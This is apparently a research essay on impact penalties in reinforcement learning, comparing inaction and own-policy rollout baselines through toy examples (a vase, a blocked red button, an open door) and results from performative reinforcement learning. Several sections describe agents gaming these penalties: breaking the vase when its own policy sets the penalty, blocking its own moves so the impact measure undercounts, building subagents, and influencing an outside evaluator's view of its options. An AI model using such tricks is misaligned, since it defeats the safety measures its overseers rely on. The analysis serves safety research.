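For tasks with rare rewards, Krakovna also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, with inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end. This would at least keep the baseline from becoming outdated. A year later, she told AXRP that the longer an agent acts, the further it moves from a world in which it never acted, and the less relevant that world becomes as a comparison. She also described restarting after each sub-task as ad hoc.

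### A separate default policy

In the comments on the same post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" inaction policy and using it for the stepwise baseline in every state. This policy would capture what normally happens, and AUP would then improve on it. For the car, it might be a mediocre driver who stays on the road and stops at red lights. This is attractive because, as the last column of the table shows, the agent gets no penalty for ordinary driving, the full penalty for spilling the coffee, and a penalty for running the red light at the moment it drives through.

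If the designer trains the default policy first and then freezes it, the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's own policy. The dependence returns if the designer keeps improving the default by replacing it with the latest version of the agent. The model has to predict the results of the default policy's actions, which requires more than predicting the results of a no-op but possibly less than predicting the results of the agent's full range of behaviour.

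The difficulty is deciding what to train the default policy to do. Turner's comment doesn't specify a reward for it. If the designer uses the task reward alone, the default robot will walk through the vase, and the agent can then break the vase without penalty. If the designer rewards the default policy for behaving safely, they must already know what safe behaviour is, and the impact penalty was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

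Another commenter asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, and Krakovna objected on similar grounds. Specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact penalties are meant to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues also intend the baseline to be a default course of events. A driver who stops at red lights is more than that, because the driver's behaviour already reflects a judgement about what the car should do.

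A designer can also write a fixed default policy by hand, and a simple rule such as braking makes the rollouts fairly easy to simulate. But Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge is time-consuming and not always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in such applications.

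### Later work

The closest test of these ideas comes from research on safety constraints. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, trained simulated vehicles with a penalty for "counterfactual harm". At each state, the penalty is the amount by which the worst safety violation under the learner's own policy exceeds the worst that a default policy would have produced from the same state under the same random disturbances. This resembles the proposal by Lindner and colleagues, except that the baseline branch follows a hand-designed emergency manoeuvre instead of doing nothing. In the baseline, a rover in a U-shaped corridor brakes as hard as it can and steers towards the middle, and a tractor with a trailer brakes and holds its wheels still.

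Vaskov and colleagues tested each method from 20,000 starting positions, many of them too dangerous for the default policy to avoid a violation. For the rover, the best harm-based version caused harm in 2% of runs, compared with 4–10% for methods that did not compare the learner with the default at each state. For parking the trailer, the best harm-based version caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 16–23% for those other methods. The best version for the rover penalized the probability of harm, but that version caused harm in 17% of trailer runs, where penalizing the severity of harm worked best.

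The experiment also suggests that the agent's own branch need not require much extra computation. Vaskov and colleagues took it from the runs the learner was already making in training, so they had to simulate only the default policy. They did this for four or five steps from each state and used a learned estimate of what came later. These simulations and the additional value estimates lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the trailer. The method required a simulator that could replay the same disturbances under a different policy. The penalty at each state still depends on what the learner will do next, and the algorithm re-estimates it as the policy changes.

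We can conclude less from these results about side effects in general, because the designers specified in advance that leaving the corridor or hitting an obstacle counted as a violation. An impact penalty has to work without such a list, so the coffee problem would still need a separate solution. The learner is also not penalized for being safer than the default, which removes the penalty for steering but would not discourage an agent from gaining power.

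More recent methods avoid the question by leaving out the rollout. The one-step penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* does this and counts only losses. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare each action with a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. They subtract a penalty proportional to the probability that the chosen action gives the affected individual a worse result.

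In Li and colleagues' illustration, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter. Li and colleagues can estimate the penalty from recorded data without a simulator, but they must assume how strongly a patient's results under the two treatments are correlated, because they can't estimate this from the data. The penalty for an operation doesn't depend on which treatment the policy chooses next, but it covers only the outcome measured at that step, so it excludes complications that appear later.

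## Which policies are optimal under a penalty computed from themselves?

With own-policy rollouts, a policy is self-consistent if it is optimal under the penalty computed from that same policy. Every finite, discounted problem has at least one such policy. Some problems have several, and one of them may produce the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent.

### The definition

The reward starts from the rollout value of Krakovna and colleagues, with the agent's own policy π in place of the no-ops:

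RVπ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ E[V(sₖ)], for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The rollout begins at s₀ = s, and π chooses every action from there. V is still the reachability of a target state or the optimal value of an auxiliary goal, and it doesn't depend on π. The deviation for action a in state s compares the expected rollout value after a pause with the expected rollout value after a:

dπ(s, a) = f(RVπ after ∅ − RVπ after a),

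where f either takes the absolute value or counts only losses. With several target states or auxiliary goals, the designer averages over them. The agent then receives

rπ(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ dπ(s, a).

This formula uses the agent's policy on both branches. Lindner and colleagues suggest a version that differs only in the first term, which becomes the value of an inaction rollout.

To test whether π is self-consistent, the designer fixes the penalty at the one computed from π, which makes rπ an ordinary reward. The policy is self-consistent if no other policy then earns more from any state. The test must include states that the agent would reach only by pausing, because the baseline rollouts begin there.

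The same idea appears in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which studies problems where the environment responds directly to the agent's policy. For example, other drivers may cut off self-driving cars more often if they know that these cars rarely take risks, so the result of careful driving depends on the car's general policy as well as its current action. The paper calls a policy strongly ratifiable if it only takes actions with the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. A policy is strongly ratifiable in all states exactly when it is self-consistent, because under a fixed reward, a policy that no single change of action can improve is already optimal.

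### Why at least one exists

Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and auxiliary goals, and γ is below 1. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities. The set of all policies is closed, bounded and convex, which means that averaging the probabilities of two policies in each state gives another policy.

The reward rπ changes continuously with π because the rollout value does and both versions of f are continuous. The rollout value is continuous because its first K terms are polynomials in the policy's probabilities and the later terms together have a weight of only γᴷ.

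For any fixed π, the policies that are optimal for rπ in every state also form a convex set. Each state has one or more best actions, and a policy is optimal in every state exactly when it chooses only among these. Any average of two such policies also chooses only among the best actions, so it is optimal too.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) points out that this step would fail if the definition required optimality only from the starting state. Suppose a robot can do equally well in the left room or the right room. One policy goes left and would behave badly on the right, and the other goes right and would behave badly on the left. Both are optimal from the start, but their average enters each room half the time and, once inside, behaves badly half the time.

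Also, if policies πₙ converge to π, and optimal responses σₙ to πₙ converge to σ, then σ is an optimal response to π. This follows because changing every reward by at most ε changes the optimal value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies here. If a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the limit condition holds, then some point lies in the subset assigned to it. In this case, that point is a policy that is optimal under the penalty computed from it.

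*FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) recounts how Takahashi used a theorem of this kind in 1964 to prove that discounted games with several players have equilibria. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, Zhu and Han (2026) give the same argument for an agent whose beliefs about the world depend on its own behaviour. Bell and colleagues state the result for every problem in which rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, a class that includes both versions of own-policy rollouts.

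The proof needs continuity, so it would no longer apply if a designer ignored all deviations below some threshold, because that would introduce a jump. The proof also needs convexity, which is why the theorem guarantees only a policy that may randomise. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which the only ratifiable policy is random. A traveller must choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in the city the traveller is more likely to choose. But that reward doesn't come from an impact penalty, so the example doesn't settle whether own-policy rollouts always allow a deterministic solution.

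### A vase in the way

In a constructed example, a vase blocks a robot's path. Walking through the vase earns 1 point and breaks it for good. Pausing earns no points and changes nothing. V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The example uses γ = 0.9 and λ = 2.

Suppose the robot's policy is to walk through with probability p at each step. After a pause, the vase is still whole k steps later with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the rollout value is

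0.1 × Σₖ 0.9ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Once the robot has walked through, the rollout value is 0. The deviation d for walking through is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p), and the robot's net reward is 1 − 2d. If the net reward is positive, the best response is to walk through at once, since waiting only discounts the gain. If it is negative, the best response is never to walk through.

| Probability p in the penalty | Deviation d | Net reward for walking through | Best response |
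|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | p = 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.38 | p = 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.5 | 0 | any p |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.64 | p = 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | p = 1 |

A policy that breaks the vase with probability p per step is self-consistent if p is among the best responses to the penalty computed from it. Three policies qualify, with p = 0, p = 1/9 and p = 1. If the robot would break the vase at the next step anyway, breaking it now incurs a deviation of only 0.1, because pausing keeps the vase whole for just one more step. With inaction rollouts, the deviation is 1 whatever the robot plans, so the net reward for breaking the vase is always −1 and only p = 0 is self-consistent.

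With own-policy rollouts, sparing the vase is self-consistent when the penalty weight λ is at least 1, and breaking it is self-consistent when λ is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so both are self-consistent when λ is between 1 and 10. The designer therefore needs a λ above 10 to rule out breaking the vase, whereas any λ above 1 is enough to protect it with inaction rollouts.

The limit also depends on how often the robot acts. Suppose each step lasts one second, and an engineer upgrades the robot to act ten times per second without changing how much it discounts the future. The discount factor per step rises to about 0.99, so one step's delay is worth about 0.01. This lowers the penalty for vandalism, and the limit on λ rises from 10 to about 95.

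A small change to the example shows why a self-consistent policy must be optimal even in states that the robot never visits. Suppose a door behind the vase closes if the robot pauses, so that breaking the vase afterwards earns nothing. Consider the policy of walking through immediately but still breaking the vase after any pause. Under this policy, the deviation for walking through is 0.1, so the robot earns 0.8, and no other policy does better from the start. But after a pause, breaking the vase has a net reward of −0.2, while standing still has a reward of 0, so the policy is not self-consistent. A robot that acts optimally after a pause would leave the vase alone. This raises the deviation at the first step to 1, so the only self-consistent policy is to spare the vase.

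### What decides between them

In the original example, nothing in the definition favours sparing the vase over breaking it. Which one the robot ends up doing can depend on the policy it starts with. In each round of retraining, the designer computes the penalty from the current policy, then finds the best policy for that penalty. If the robot starts at p = 0.5, the net reward for walking through is 0.64, so it moves to p = 1 and stays there. If it starts at p = 0.05, it moves to p = 0 and stays there.

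The policy p = 1/9 separates the two outcomes. It is self-consistent but unstable, because any small change in p leads the robot further away from it. The net reward is about 0.04 at p = 0.12 and about −0.05 at p = 0.10. Training in small steps doesn't help, since each step moves p further from 1/9.

Learning algorithms often start by choosing all actions with equal probability, so adding actions that change nothing can alter what the robot learns. With only two actions, p is 0.5, and the robot learns to break the vase. With eight more actions that change nothing, p is 0.1, and it learns to spare the vase.

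The order in which a designer tries penalty weights also affects which policy the robot learns. The unstable policy is at p = (λ − 1)/9. Suppose the designer retrains from the previous policy after each change in λ. If λ starts at 20 and is lowered, the robot spares the vase until λ falls below 1. If the designer instead raises λ from 0, the robot breaks the vase until λ exceeds 10. At λ = 5, the robot may therefore spare or break the vase under the same reward formula, depending on where λ started. This is a reason to start with a high weight and lower it.

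In a finite episode, which policies are self-consistent can depend instead on the rule for effects after the end. If the policy can depend on the time step, the circularity disappears, because the penalty at each step depends only on what the robot would do later. The designer can then use backward induction, finding the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. This always produces a deterministic self-consistent policy, since the designer can pick a single best action at each step.

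Suppose that rollouts continue after the episode ends, with the robot inactive. At the last step, pausing leaves the vase intact forever, so walking through has a deviation of 1 and a net reward of −1. The robot therefore spares the vase. At the step before, the rollout after a pause includes this decision to spare the vase, so walking through again has a deviation of 1. The same holds at every earlier step, so p = 0 throughout.

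Now suppose that rollouts stop when the episode ends. After the last action only one state remains, with a weight of 1 − γ = 0.1, so the deviation for walking through is 0.1 and the net reward is 0.8. The robot therefore walks through and breaks the vase. At the step before, pausing would keep the vase intact for only one more step, so the deviation is again 0.1. Walking through now gives 0.8, and waiting until the last step is worth only 0.72. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so p = 1 throughout.

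However long the episode is, the treatment of the last step determines what the robot does at the first. The result reverses if the designer cuts off the rollouts but rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The last state then has a weight of 1 instead of 0.1, and the robot spares the vase.

### Self-consistent and best are different

An agent could also evaluate each policy under the penalty computed from that policy, instead of holding the penalty fixed. Mandal and colleagues make this distinction in performative reinforcement learning, the study of agents whose policy changes the rewards or dynamics of their environment. They define a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. A performatively optimal policy has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it would bring about.

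Stability in this sense resembles self-consistency, except that Mandal and colleagues require optimality only from the starting distribution. In their motivating cases, the policy changes the environment, as when a recommender system changes its users or a self-driving car changes how pedestrians behave. With own-policy rollouts, the environment stays the same and only the penalty changes with the policy.

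Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single state and two actions. If the agent plays action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. Whenever θ is above 0, b earns more than a, so the only stable policy is always to play b, which earns ½ per step. But playing a in a quarter of steps raises the reward for b enough to bring the average reward to ½ + ε/8. That policy earns more but is unstable, because an agent that took the rewards as given would stop playing a.

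In the vase example, always breaking the vase earns 0.8 and always sparing it earns 0, each under the penalty computed from that policy. For every λ below 10, p = 1 gives the highest total. An agent that accounted for its effect on the penalty would therefore choose the policy of always breaking the vase.

The version that Lindner and colleagues suggest reverses this. The baseline branch now assumes inaction, so walking through always has a deviation of 1 and a net reward of −1. Pausing has a deviation too, because the robot may break the vase later in the actual branch:

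d for pausing = 1 − 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Sparing the vase is the best policy under its own penalty, earning 0, while p = 1 earns −1. But p = 1 is also self-consistent. If the penalty is computed on the assumption that the robot will break the vase at the next opportunity, the robot loses 0.9λ, or 1.8 points, each time it pauses. It loses only 1 point by breaking the vase, with no further penalty, so it breaks it. This holds for every λ, because a higher λ also raises the penalty for waiting. Retraining leads to p = 0 only if the robot starts with a p below about 0.006, and no choice of λ raises that limit above about 0.012. A robot that starts at p = 0.05 would learn to spare the vase under the symmetric version but to break it under this one.

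Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. They treat stable policies as a second-best aim and give the first method that finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. The method requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy and that the objective include a sufficiently strong extra term rewarding randomness. Preferring optimal policies to stable ones makes sense if the designer cares about the changed rewards themselves. But an impact penalty is a stand-in for harm, and a policy may score well because it makes the penalty small while doing the same damage, as in the symmetric version, where the performatively optimal policy would have the robot break the vase.

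In the variant with the closing door, the best policy from the start includes smashing the vase after a pause, even though smashing it earns no reward. A robot that reoptimised at that point would not smash the vase, so it could gain from this policy only by committing to it in advance.

### When retraining converges

For the original vase, retraining settles after one round, but in general it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a simple example. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and a designer who retrains on the latest outcome gets the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

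The example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced performative stability for predictive models. The paper proves that retraining converges if the data respond only weakly to the model and the training objective is sufficiently curved, meaning that it has a single clear optimum that moves only slightly when the data change slightly. Each round of retraining then brings any two models closer together, so retraining reaches the same stable point from any starting model.

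Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this curvature. An agent's total reward is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so a tiny change in reward can move the optimum from one extreme to another. This is what happens to the robot near p = 1/9. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a regulariser, which is half the sum of the squared visit counts multiplied by a strength η. The counts are discounted in the same way as rewards. If η is large enough, retraining converges to a single stable policy from any start. When only the rewards respond to the policy, as with own-policy rollouts, the condition becomes

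η > 24 × S^(3/2) × εᵣ / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and εᵣ measures how strongly the rewards respond to changes in the visit counts.

In the vase example, S = 2 and εᵣ is about 0.15, if the robot still has two actions after breaking the vase. The theorem then requires η to be about 100,000, for a task with a reward of 1 point. With so much regularisation, the robot mostly tries to even out its visit counts, and the task reward and the impact penalty hardly matter. Retraining converges, but the resulting robot walks through the vase with a probability of about 0.19 at each step, so it will eventually break it.

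The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller η may often work. But the original problem has three self-consistent policies, so any η that guarantees convergence to a single policy must make the regulariser remove at least two of them. Mandal and colleagues prove that the regularised result is approximately stable for the original reward, with an error proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9.

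Their experiments show the same trade-off in a milder form. One agent steers a figure across a grid, and other agents, which respond to its policy, can override its moves. A parameter controls how abruptly they respond. When the responses were very abrupt, retraining did not settle within 1,000 rounds. When they were smoother, it settled only if the regulariser was strong enough, and stronger regularisation made it settle faster. Training with small gradient steps also converged, while training with large ones diverged. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to problems with too many states to list, provided that rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features.

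Bell and colleagues prove a similar restriction for agents that learn action values as they go. If such an agent becomes greedy over time, its value estimates are accurate in the limit, and its policy converges, then that policy is ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. So if Q-learning under a continually updated own-policy penalty converges while still exploring every state, it converges to a self-consistent policy. But it may not converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among the actions, and a standard learner drifts away from that policy whenever it gets close. That problem doesn't involve an impact penalty either, but it shows that training may not find a self-consistent policy even when one exists.

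*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives these results as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies directly. This could backfire for impact penalties, because breaking the vase is the best whole policy under the symmetric version.

### Choosing a policy by lottery

Recent work avoids the problem of convergence by requiring a mixture of policies, rather than a single policy, to be stable. One policy is drawn at random from the mixture at the start of each episode and followed throughout. The mixture is stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that the drawn policies produce.

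Farina and Perdomo prove that, for predictive models, such mixtures are easy to find. The designer runs any learning algorithm whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then draws at random from all the models the algorithm produced. This needs no assumption about how the data respond. But they report that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when the response is strong, even if the model is known to exist. PPAD-hard problems include finding equilibria in games, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them.

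Reinforcement learning is harder if the policy also changes how the environment moves from state to state. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent must survive several steps in a row, and the environment always switches to whichever of two sets of dangers the agent's policy handles worse. For every mixture in that example, some alternative policy can do substantially better.

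This obstacle doesn't arise with own-policy rollouts, because the policy changes only the penalty. Mandal's theorem then guarantees a stable mixture to any desired accuracy, however abruptly the rewards respond. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round, it computes the value of every action in every state under the current policy and penalty, and shifts probability towards the actions with higher values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible gain from switching to another policy after T rounds is at most

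(1/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln A / 2T),

where A is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gain below 0.1 takes about 350,000 rounds.

The guarantee covers stability but not safety. For the robot with two actions, the algorithm starts at p = 0.5, where walking through has the higher value, so almost all the policies in the final mixture break the vase. Mixtures also add new stable outcomes. If the designer tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide between always sparing the vase and always breaking it, the robot earns 0.4 on average. Under an alternative policy, the net reward for walking through would be −1 half the time and 0.8 the other half, which averages −0.1, so the robot could earn at most 0. The coin toss is therefore stable, and so is any other lottery between self-consistent policies.

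*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a stable mixture of predictive models can be turned into a single stable model, but only under the earlier conditions that the objective is well-curved and the response is smooth. The objective in the vase problem lacks this curvature. Averaging the two policies in the coin toss gives p = 0.5, which is not self-consistent, and retraining from there leads to a broken vase.

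## Does the agent gain by restricting its own later choices?

An agent with an impact penalty can sometimes raise its total by restricting its later options. It may even accept a loss to impose the restriction, which is what time inconsistency means here. This problem already exists in attainable utility preservation (AUP), even though its formula does not include the agent's own policy. Own-policy rollouts add a different problem, in which the agent makes a good plan and then has no reason to carry it out.

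### Blocking moves that the robot would never make

Stuart Armstrong argued in a comment on Vika's post about baselines that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. Armstrong's 2020 example is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The task is to reach the blue button, eight moves away, which gives a reward of r the first time the robot stands on it. The only auxiliary goal is to reach the red button, which is worth p the first time. The red button is three squares south of the midpoint of the robot's path, so the robot starts seven moves from it, comes within three, and ends seven moves away.

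The best policy for the red button earns pγᵐ from m moves away. Moving one square closer instead of pausing changes this value by p(γᵐ⁻¹ − γᵐ), which is the penalty for the move. The penalties for the first four moves add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷), because the intermediate terms cancel. The four moves away from the red button add the same penalty again, because AUP penalizes losses as well as gains. The robot can also take a 46-move detour that stays between seven and 30 moves from the red button.

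Now suppose the robot can instantly block itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. The quickest way to the red button is then to walk to the square three above it, wait for the block to end, and move south three times. This takes n + 3 turns instead of seven, so the block incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The walk to the blue button then incurs no further penalty, because the robot would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stood, and so would need the same number of turns to reach the red button whether it moved or paused.

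The table gives the totals for p = 1 and r = 1.2. Its last row adds a shorter block to Armstrong's options.

| Plan | Total | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.015 | 0.478 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.862 | −0.854 |
| Block for 31 turns, then short route | rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | 0.066 | 0.273 |
| Block for 12 turns, then short route | rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) | 0.244 | 0.561 |

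At γ = 0.9, blocking for 31 turns is better than any plan without a block. But this depends on the discount factor. Blocking beats the short route only if

3γ⁴ − γⁿ < 2.

For n = 31, the left side is 1.93 at γ = 0.9 and 2.24 at γ = 0.95, so at γ = 0.95 the robot does better by taking the short route without blocking anything.

Shortening the block to twelve turns removes this exception. Twelve turns are enough to cover the walk, because the robot reaches the blue button with four turns left and is then four squares to the side of the red button. With x = γ⁴, the condition for n = 12 becomes 3x − x³ < 2, which is equivalent to (1 − x)²(2 + x) > 0 and holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

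The formulas in the table discount the reward but not the penalties, as Armstrong did. An agent that maximises the discounted total of its AUP reward would discount both. The short route is then worth 0.161 at γ = 0.9, because some of its penalties come late, while the penalty for a block comes at the start. The 31-turn block is now worth less than the short route, but the 12-turn block is still worth more, again at every discount factor.

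Agents usually restrict themselves to prevent something they would otherwise do. Armstrong points out that this robot doesn't want to go south, with or without the block. It restricts only moves that matter to the penalty, because the penalty values the red button under the best policy for reaching it. With γ = 0.9 and the undiscounted penalties in the table, the robot would give up to 0.229 points to anyone who stopped it from doing something it was never going to do. Armstrong objects to time inconsistency mainly because an environment can take reward from such an agent and give it nothing useful in return.

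Inaction rollouts don't remove the agent's incentive to restrict its own later choices. If the simulated robot waits for l steps before the comparison, the block must last l turns longer, but the penalty for the block is the same. Armstrong suggested multiplying each penalty by γˡ when rollouts are used. Alex Turner replied that this extra discount doesn't apply, because the rollout version of AUP compares the optimal values that remain after the waiting ends.

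The starting-state and initial inaction baselines have a similar flaw. In both, the imagined robot stays seven moves from the red button, so the real robot's penalty at a distance of m moves is p|γ⁷ − γᵐ|. The real robot would gain by making sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. Turner agreed that other baselines can have this effect. If completing the task also makes an agent better at an auxiliary goal, the agent will accept a small loss to reduce its later abilities and cancel out the gain. Turner added that this can be a good thing, because the agent may accept this loss by gaining power in a narrow, specialised way instead of in general.

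### Where the incentive comes from

Armstrong considered two possible causes. One was that the stepwise baseline restarts at every step, and the other was that the penalty optimises over the agent's possible policies. To decide between them, Armstrong wrote the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ),

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. The stepwise baseline state depends only on the previous state, so without A the penalty would be an ordinary reward for moving from one state to the next. The agent would then have no reason to shrink A. A penalty for each broken vase is of this type, and the robot could not reduce it by promising never to go south.

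The cause is therefore the optimisation over policies. For each auxiliary goal, AUP takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, and this maximum changes when the agent removes an action. Relative reachability also takes a maximum over policies, so it depends on A in the same way.

Armstrong added the caveat that a designer can describe the same problem without removing "south" from the set of actions, by adding a new state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. The set of actions then never changes, so the agent is technically time-consistent. But it still gains by entering the new state, where it behaves exactly as the blocked robot did.

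Rohin Shah, who summarised the example for the *Alignment Newsletter*, made a similar point. AUP gives the agent a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and such rewards normally produce time-consistent agents. This doesn't hold in the example because the block lies outside the environment but still affects the penalty. If the designer includes the block in the environment, the state must record whether the block is active. The reward is then Markovian again, but it depends on whether the block is active, which Shah thought designers would not want.

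This suggests that the robot's problem lies in how the penalty measures change, not in a conflict between its present and future preferences. Once the state includes the block, the robot has a fixed reward and discounts it at a constant rate. It has no reason to regret blocking itself, since lifting the block partway through would only bring the penalties back. The penalty is meant to detect changes in what the agent can do, but the robot can make its later moves look harmless by temporarily giving up an ability.

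Another commenter observed that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could ignore the block and value the red button as if the robot were free to move south. If the evaluator updates its view of the robot's options, the robot may be able to influence that view just by announcing that it will always follow the policy with the lowest penalty. An evaluator that believed this would stop counting the alternatives.

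Turner connected the problem to subagents, which the original agent builds to act on its behalf. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how they can undermine penalties such as AUP. The two problems are related because AUP measures only what the original agent could achieve, so if the agent builds a powerful helper while restricting itself, its measured ability may hardly change. Turner thought that solving the time inconsistency would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents, provided that the solution didn't reintroduce interference or offsetting.

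### The open door

With own-policy rollouts, the agent may want to prevent something it really would do later. An example from Krakovna and colleagues can be adapted to show this. A robot must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With inaction rollouts, the robot has no reason to close the door, just as the car had no reason to stop at the red light. Lindner and colleagues consider closing the door desirable offsetting, because the open door is a means to the task, not one of its intended results.

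Own-policy rollouts seem to solve this, since a robot that is going to close the door no longer incurs a penalty for opening it. But the robot must also have a reason to close the door when the time comes. Suppose that:

- going out earns 1 point, and closing the door costs 0.1;
- the robot has one chance to go out and, once outside, one chance to close the door;
- the deviation is 1 if the vase ends up broken in the actual rollout and whole in the baseline, and 0 otherwise, so the penalty counts only losses;
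- λ = 2, and the robot does not discount.

A pause merely delayed the damage for the robot that walked through the vase, but it cannot do so here because there is only one chance to go out.

The robot can reason backward from its last decision. If it pauses once it is outside, it misses its chance to close the door, so the vase breaks in the baseline. Leaving the door open also breaks the vase, so it incurs no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, but the penalty counts only losses, so the robot gains nothing from this and closing the door lowers its score by 0.1. It therefore leaves the door open. If the penalty also counted gains, closing the door would lower the score by another 2 points.

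At home, the rollout now includes this later decision. If the robot goes out, it will leave the door open and the vase will break, but if it pauses, the vase will stay whole. Going out is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot stays at home for a total of 0, and this is the only self-consistent policy.

If the robot could bind itself to close the door, the vase would survive in both rollouts. The robot would gain 1 for going out and lose 0.1 for closing the door, for a total of 0.9. The designer would also prefer this result, since the robot does its task and nothing breaks. But no penalty weight λ produces it unless the robot can be bound. If λ is above 1, the robot stays at home, and if λ is below 1, it goes out and leaves the door open.

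The disagreement arises because the penalty for the vase applies to the decision to open the door, but only the later decision to close it can save the vase. Before going out, the robot values closing the door at 1.9 points, because it would avoid a 2-point penalty and lose 0.1 points. Once it is outside, its actions no longer affect that penalty, so closing the door would only lose it 0.1 points.

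Making the door easier to close doesn't help. Even if closing it lost the robot only 0.001 points, the robot would leave it open and therefore stay at home, giving up 0.999 points. The initial inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the door, as it gives the car a reason to stop at the red light, but it would also bring back undesirable offsetting.

A spring that shuts the door automatically works with either type of rollout, since the door closes even if the simulated robot does nothing. A binding promise helps only with own-policy rollouts, because the simulated robot in an inaction rollout never acts and so never keeps the promise.

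### Naive, committed and foresighted agents

Economists have studied this kind of conflict since *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) analysed a person who plans how to use a fixed stock of goods over time. The person gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. As time passes, those pleasures get closer, and the original plan may no longer look best. Strotz showed that people who are free to reconsider will generally keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

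Strotz distinguished three ways of dealing with the problem. People who don't notice it keep making plans they later abandon, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. Those who notice it can precommit, either by removing later options or by arranging a penalty for their future selves. If they can't precommit, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Economists often call the first group naive and those who foresee their later choices sophisticated.

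Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, turn this into a game for artificial agents. Each time step has its own player, who chooses one action and values future rewards using that step's discount weights. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 now and choose again at the second step. The second choice is between a reward of 3 at that step and a reward of 1 at that step followed by 3 at the third.

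At the first step, the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. Its best plan is to take the rewards 1, 1 and 3, which are worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at the second step, it gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1. Taking 3 at once is now worth 9, while taking 1 and then 3 is worth 6, so the agent abandons the plan. By the original weights, it ends up with 2 + 3 = 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately, which is worth 8.

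The open door has the same structure:

| Agent | At the open door | Total | In Lattimore and Hutter's example | Total by the first step's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | goes out intending to close the door, then leaves it open | −1 | plans for 1, 1 and 3, then takes 3 early | 5 |
| Committed | goes out and closes the door | 0.9 | takes 1, 1 and 3 | 9 |
| Foresighted | stays at home | 0 | takes 4 immediately | 8 |

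The naive robot's total of −1 assumes that the designer computes the penalty from what the robot actually does next. If the designer computes it from the robot's plan instead, the robot incurs no penalty for going out or for leaving the door open. The vase still breaks, but the robot finishes with 1 point, which is more than the committed robot gets for saving the vase.

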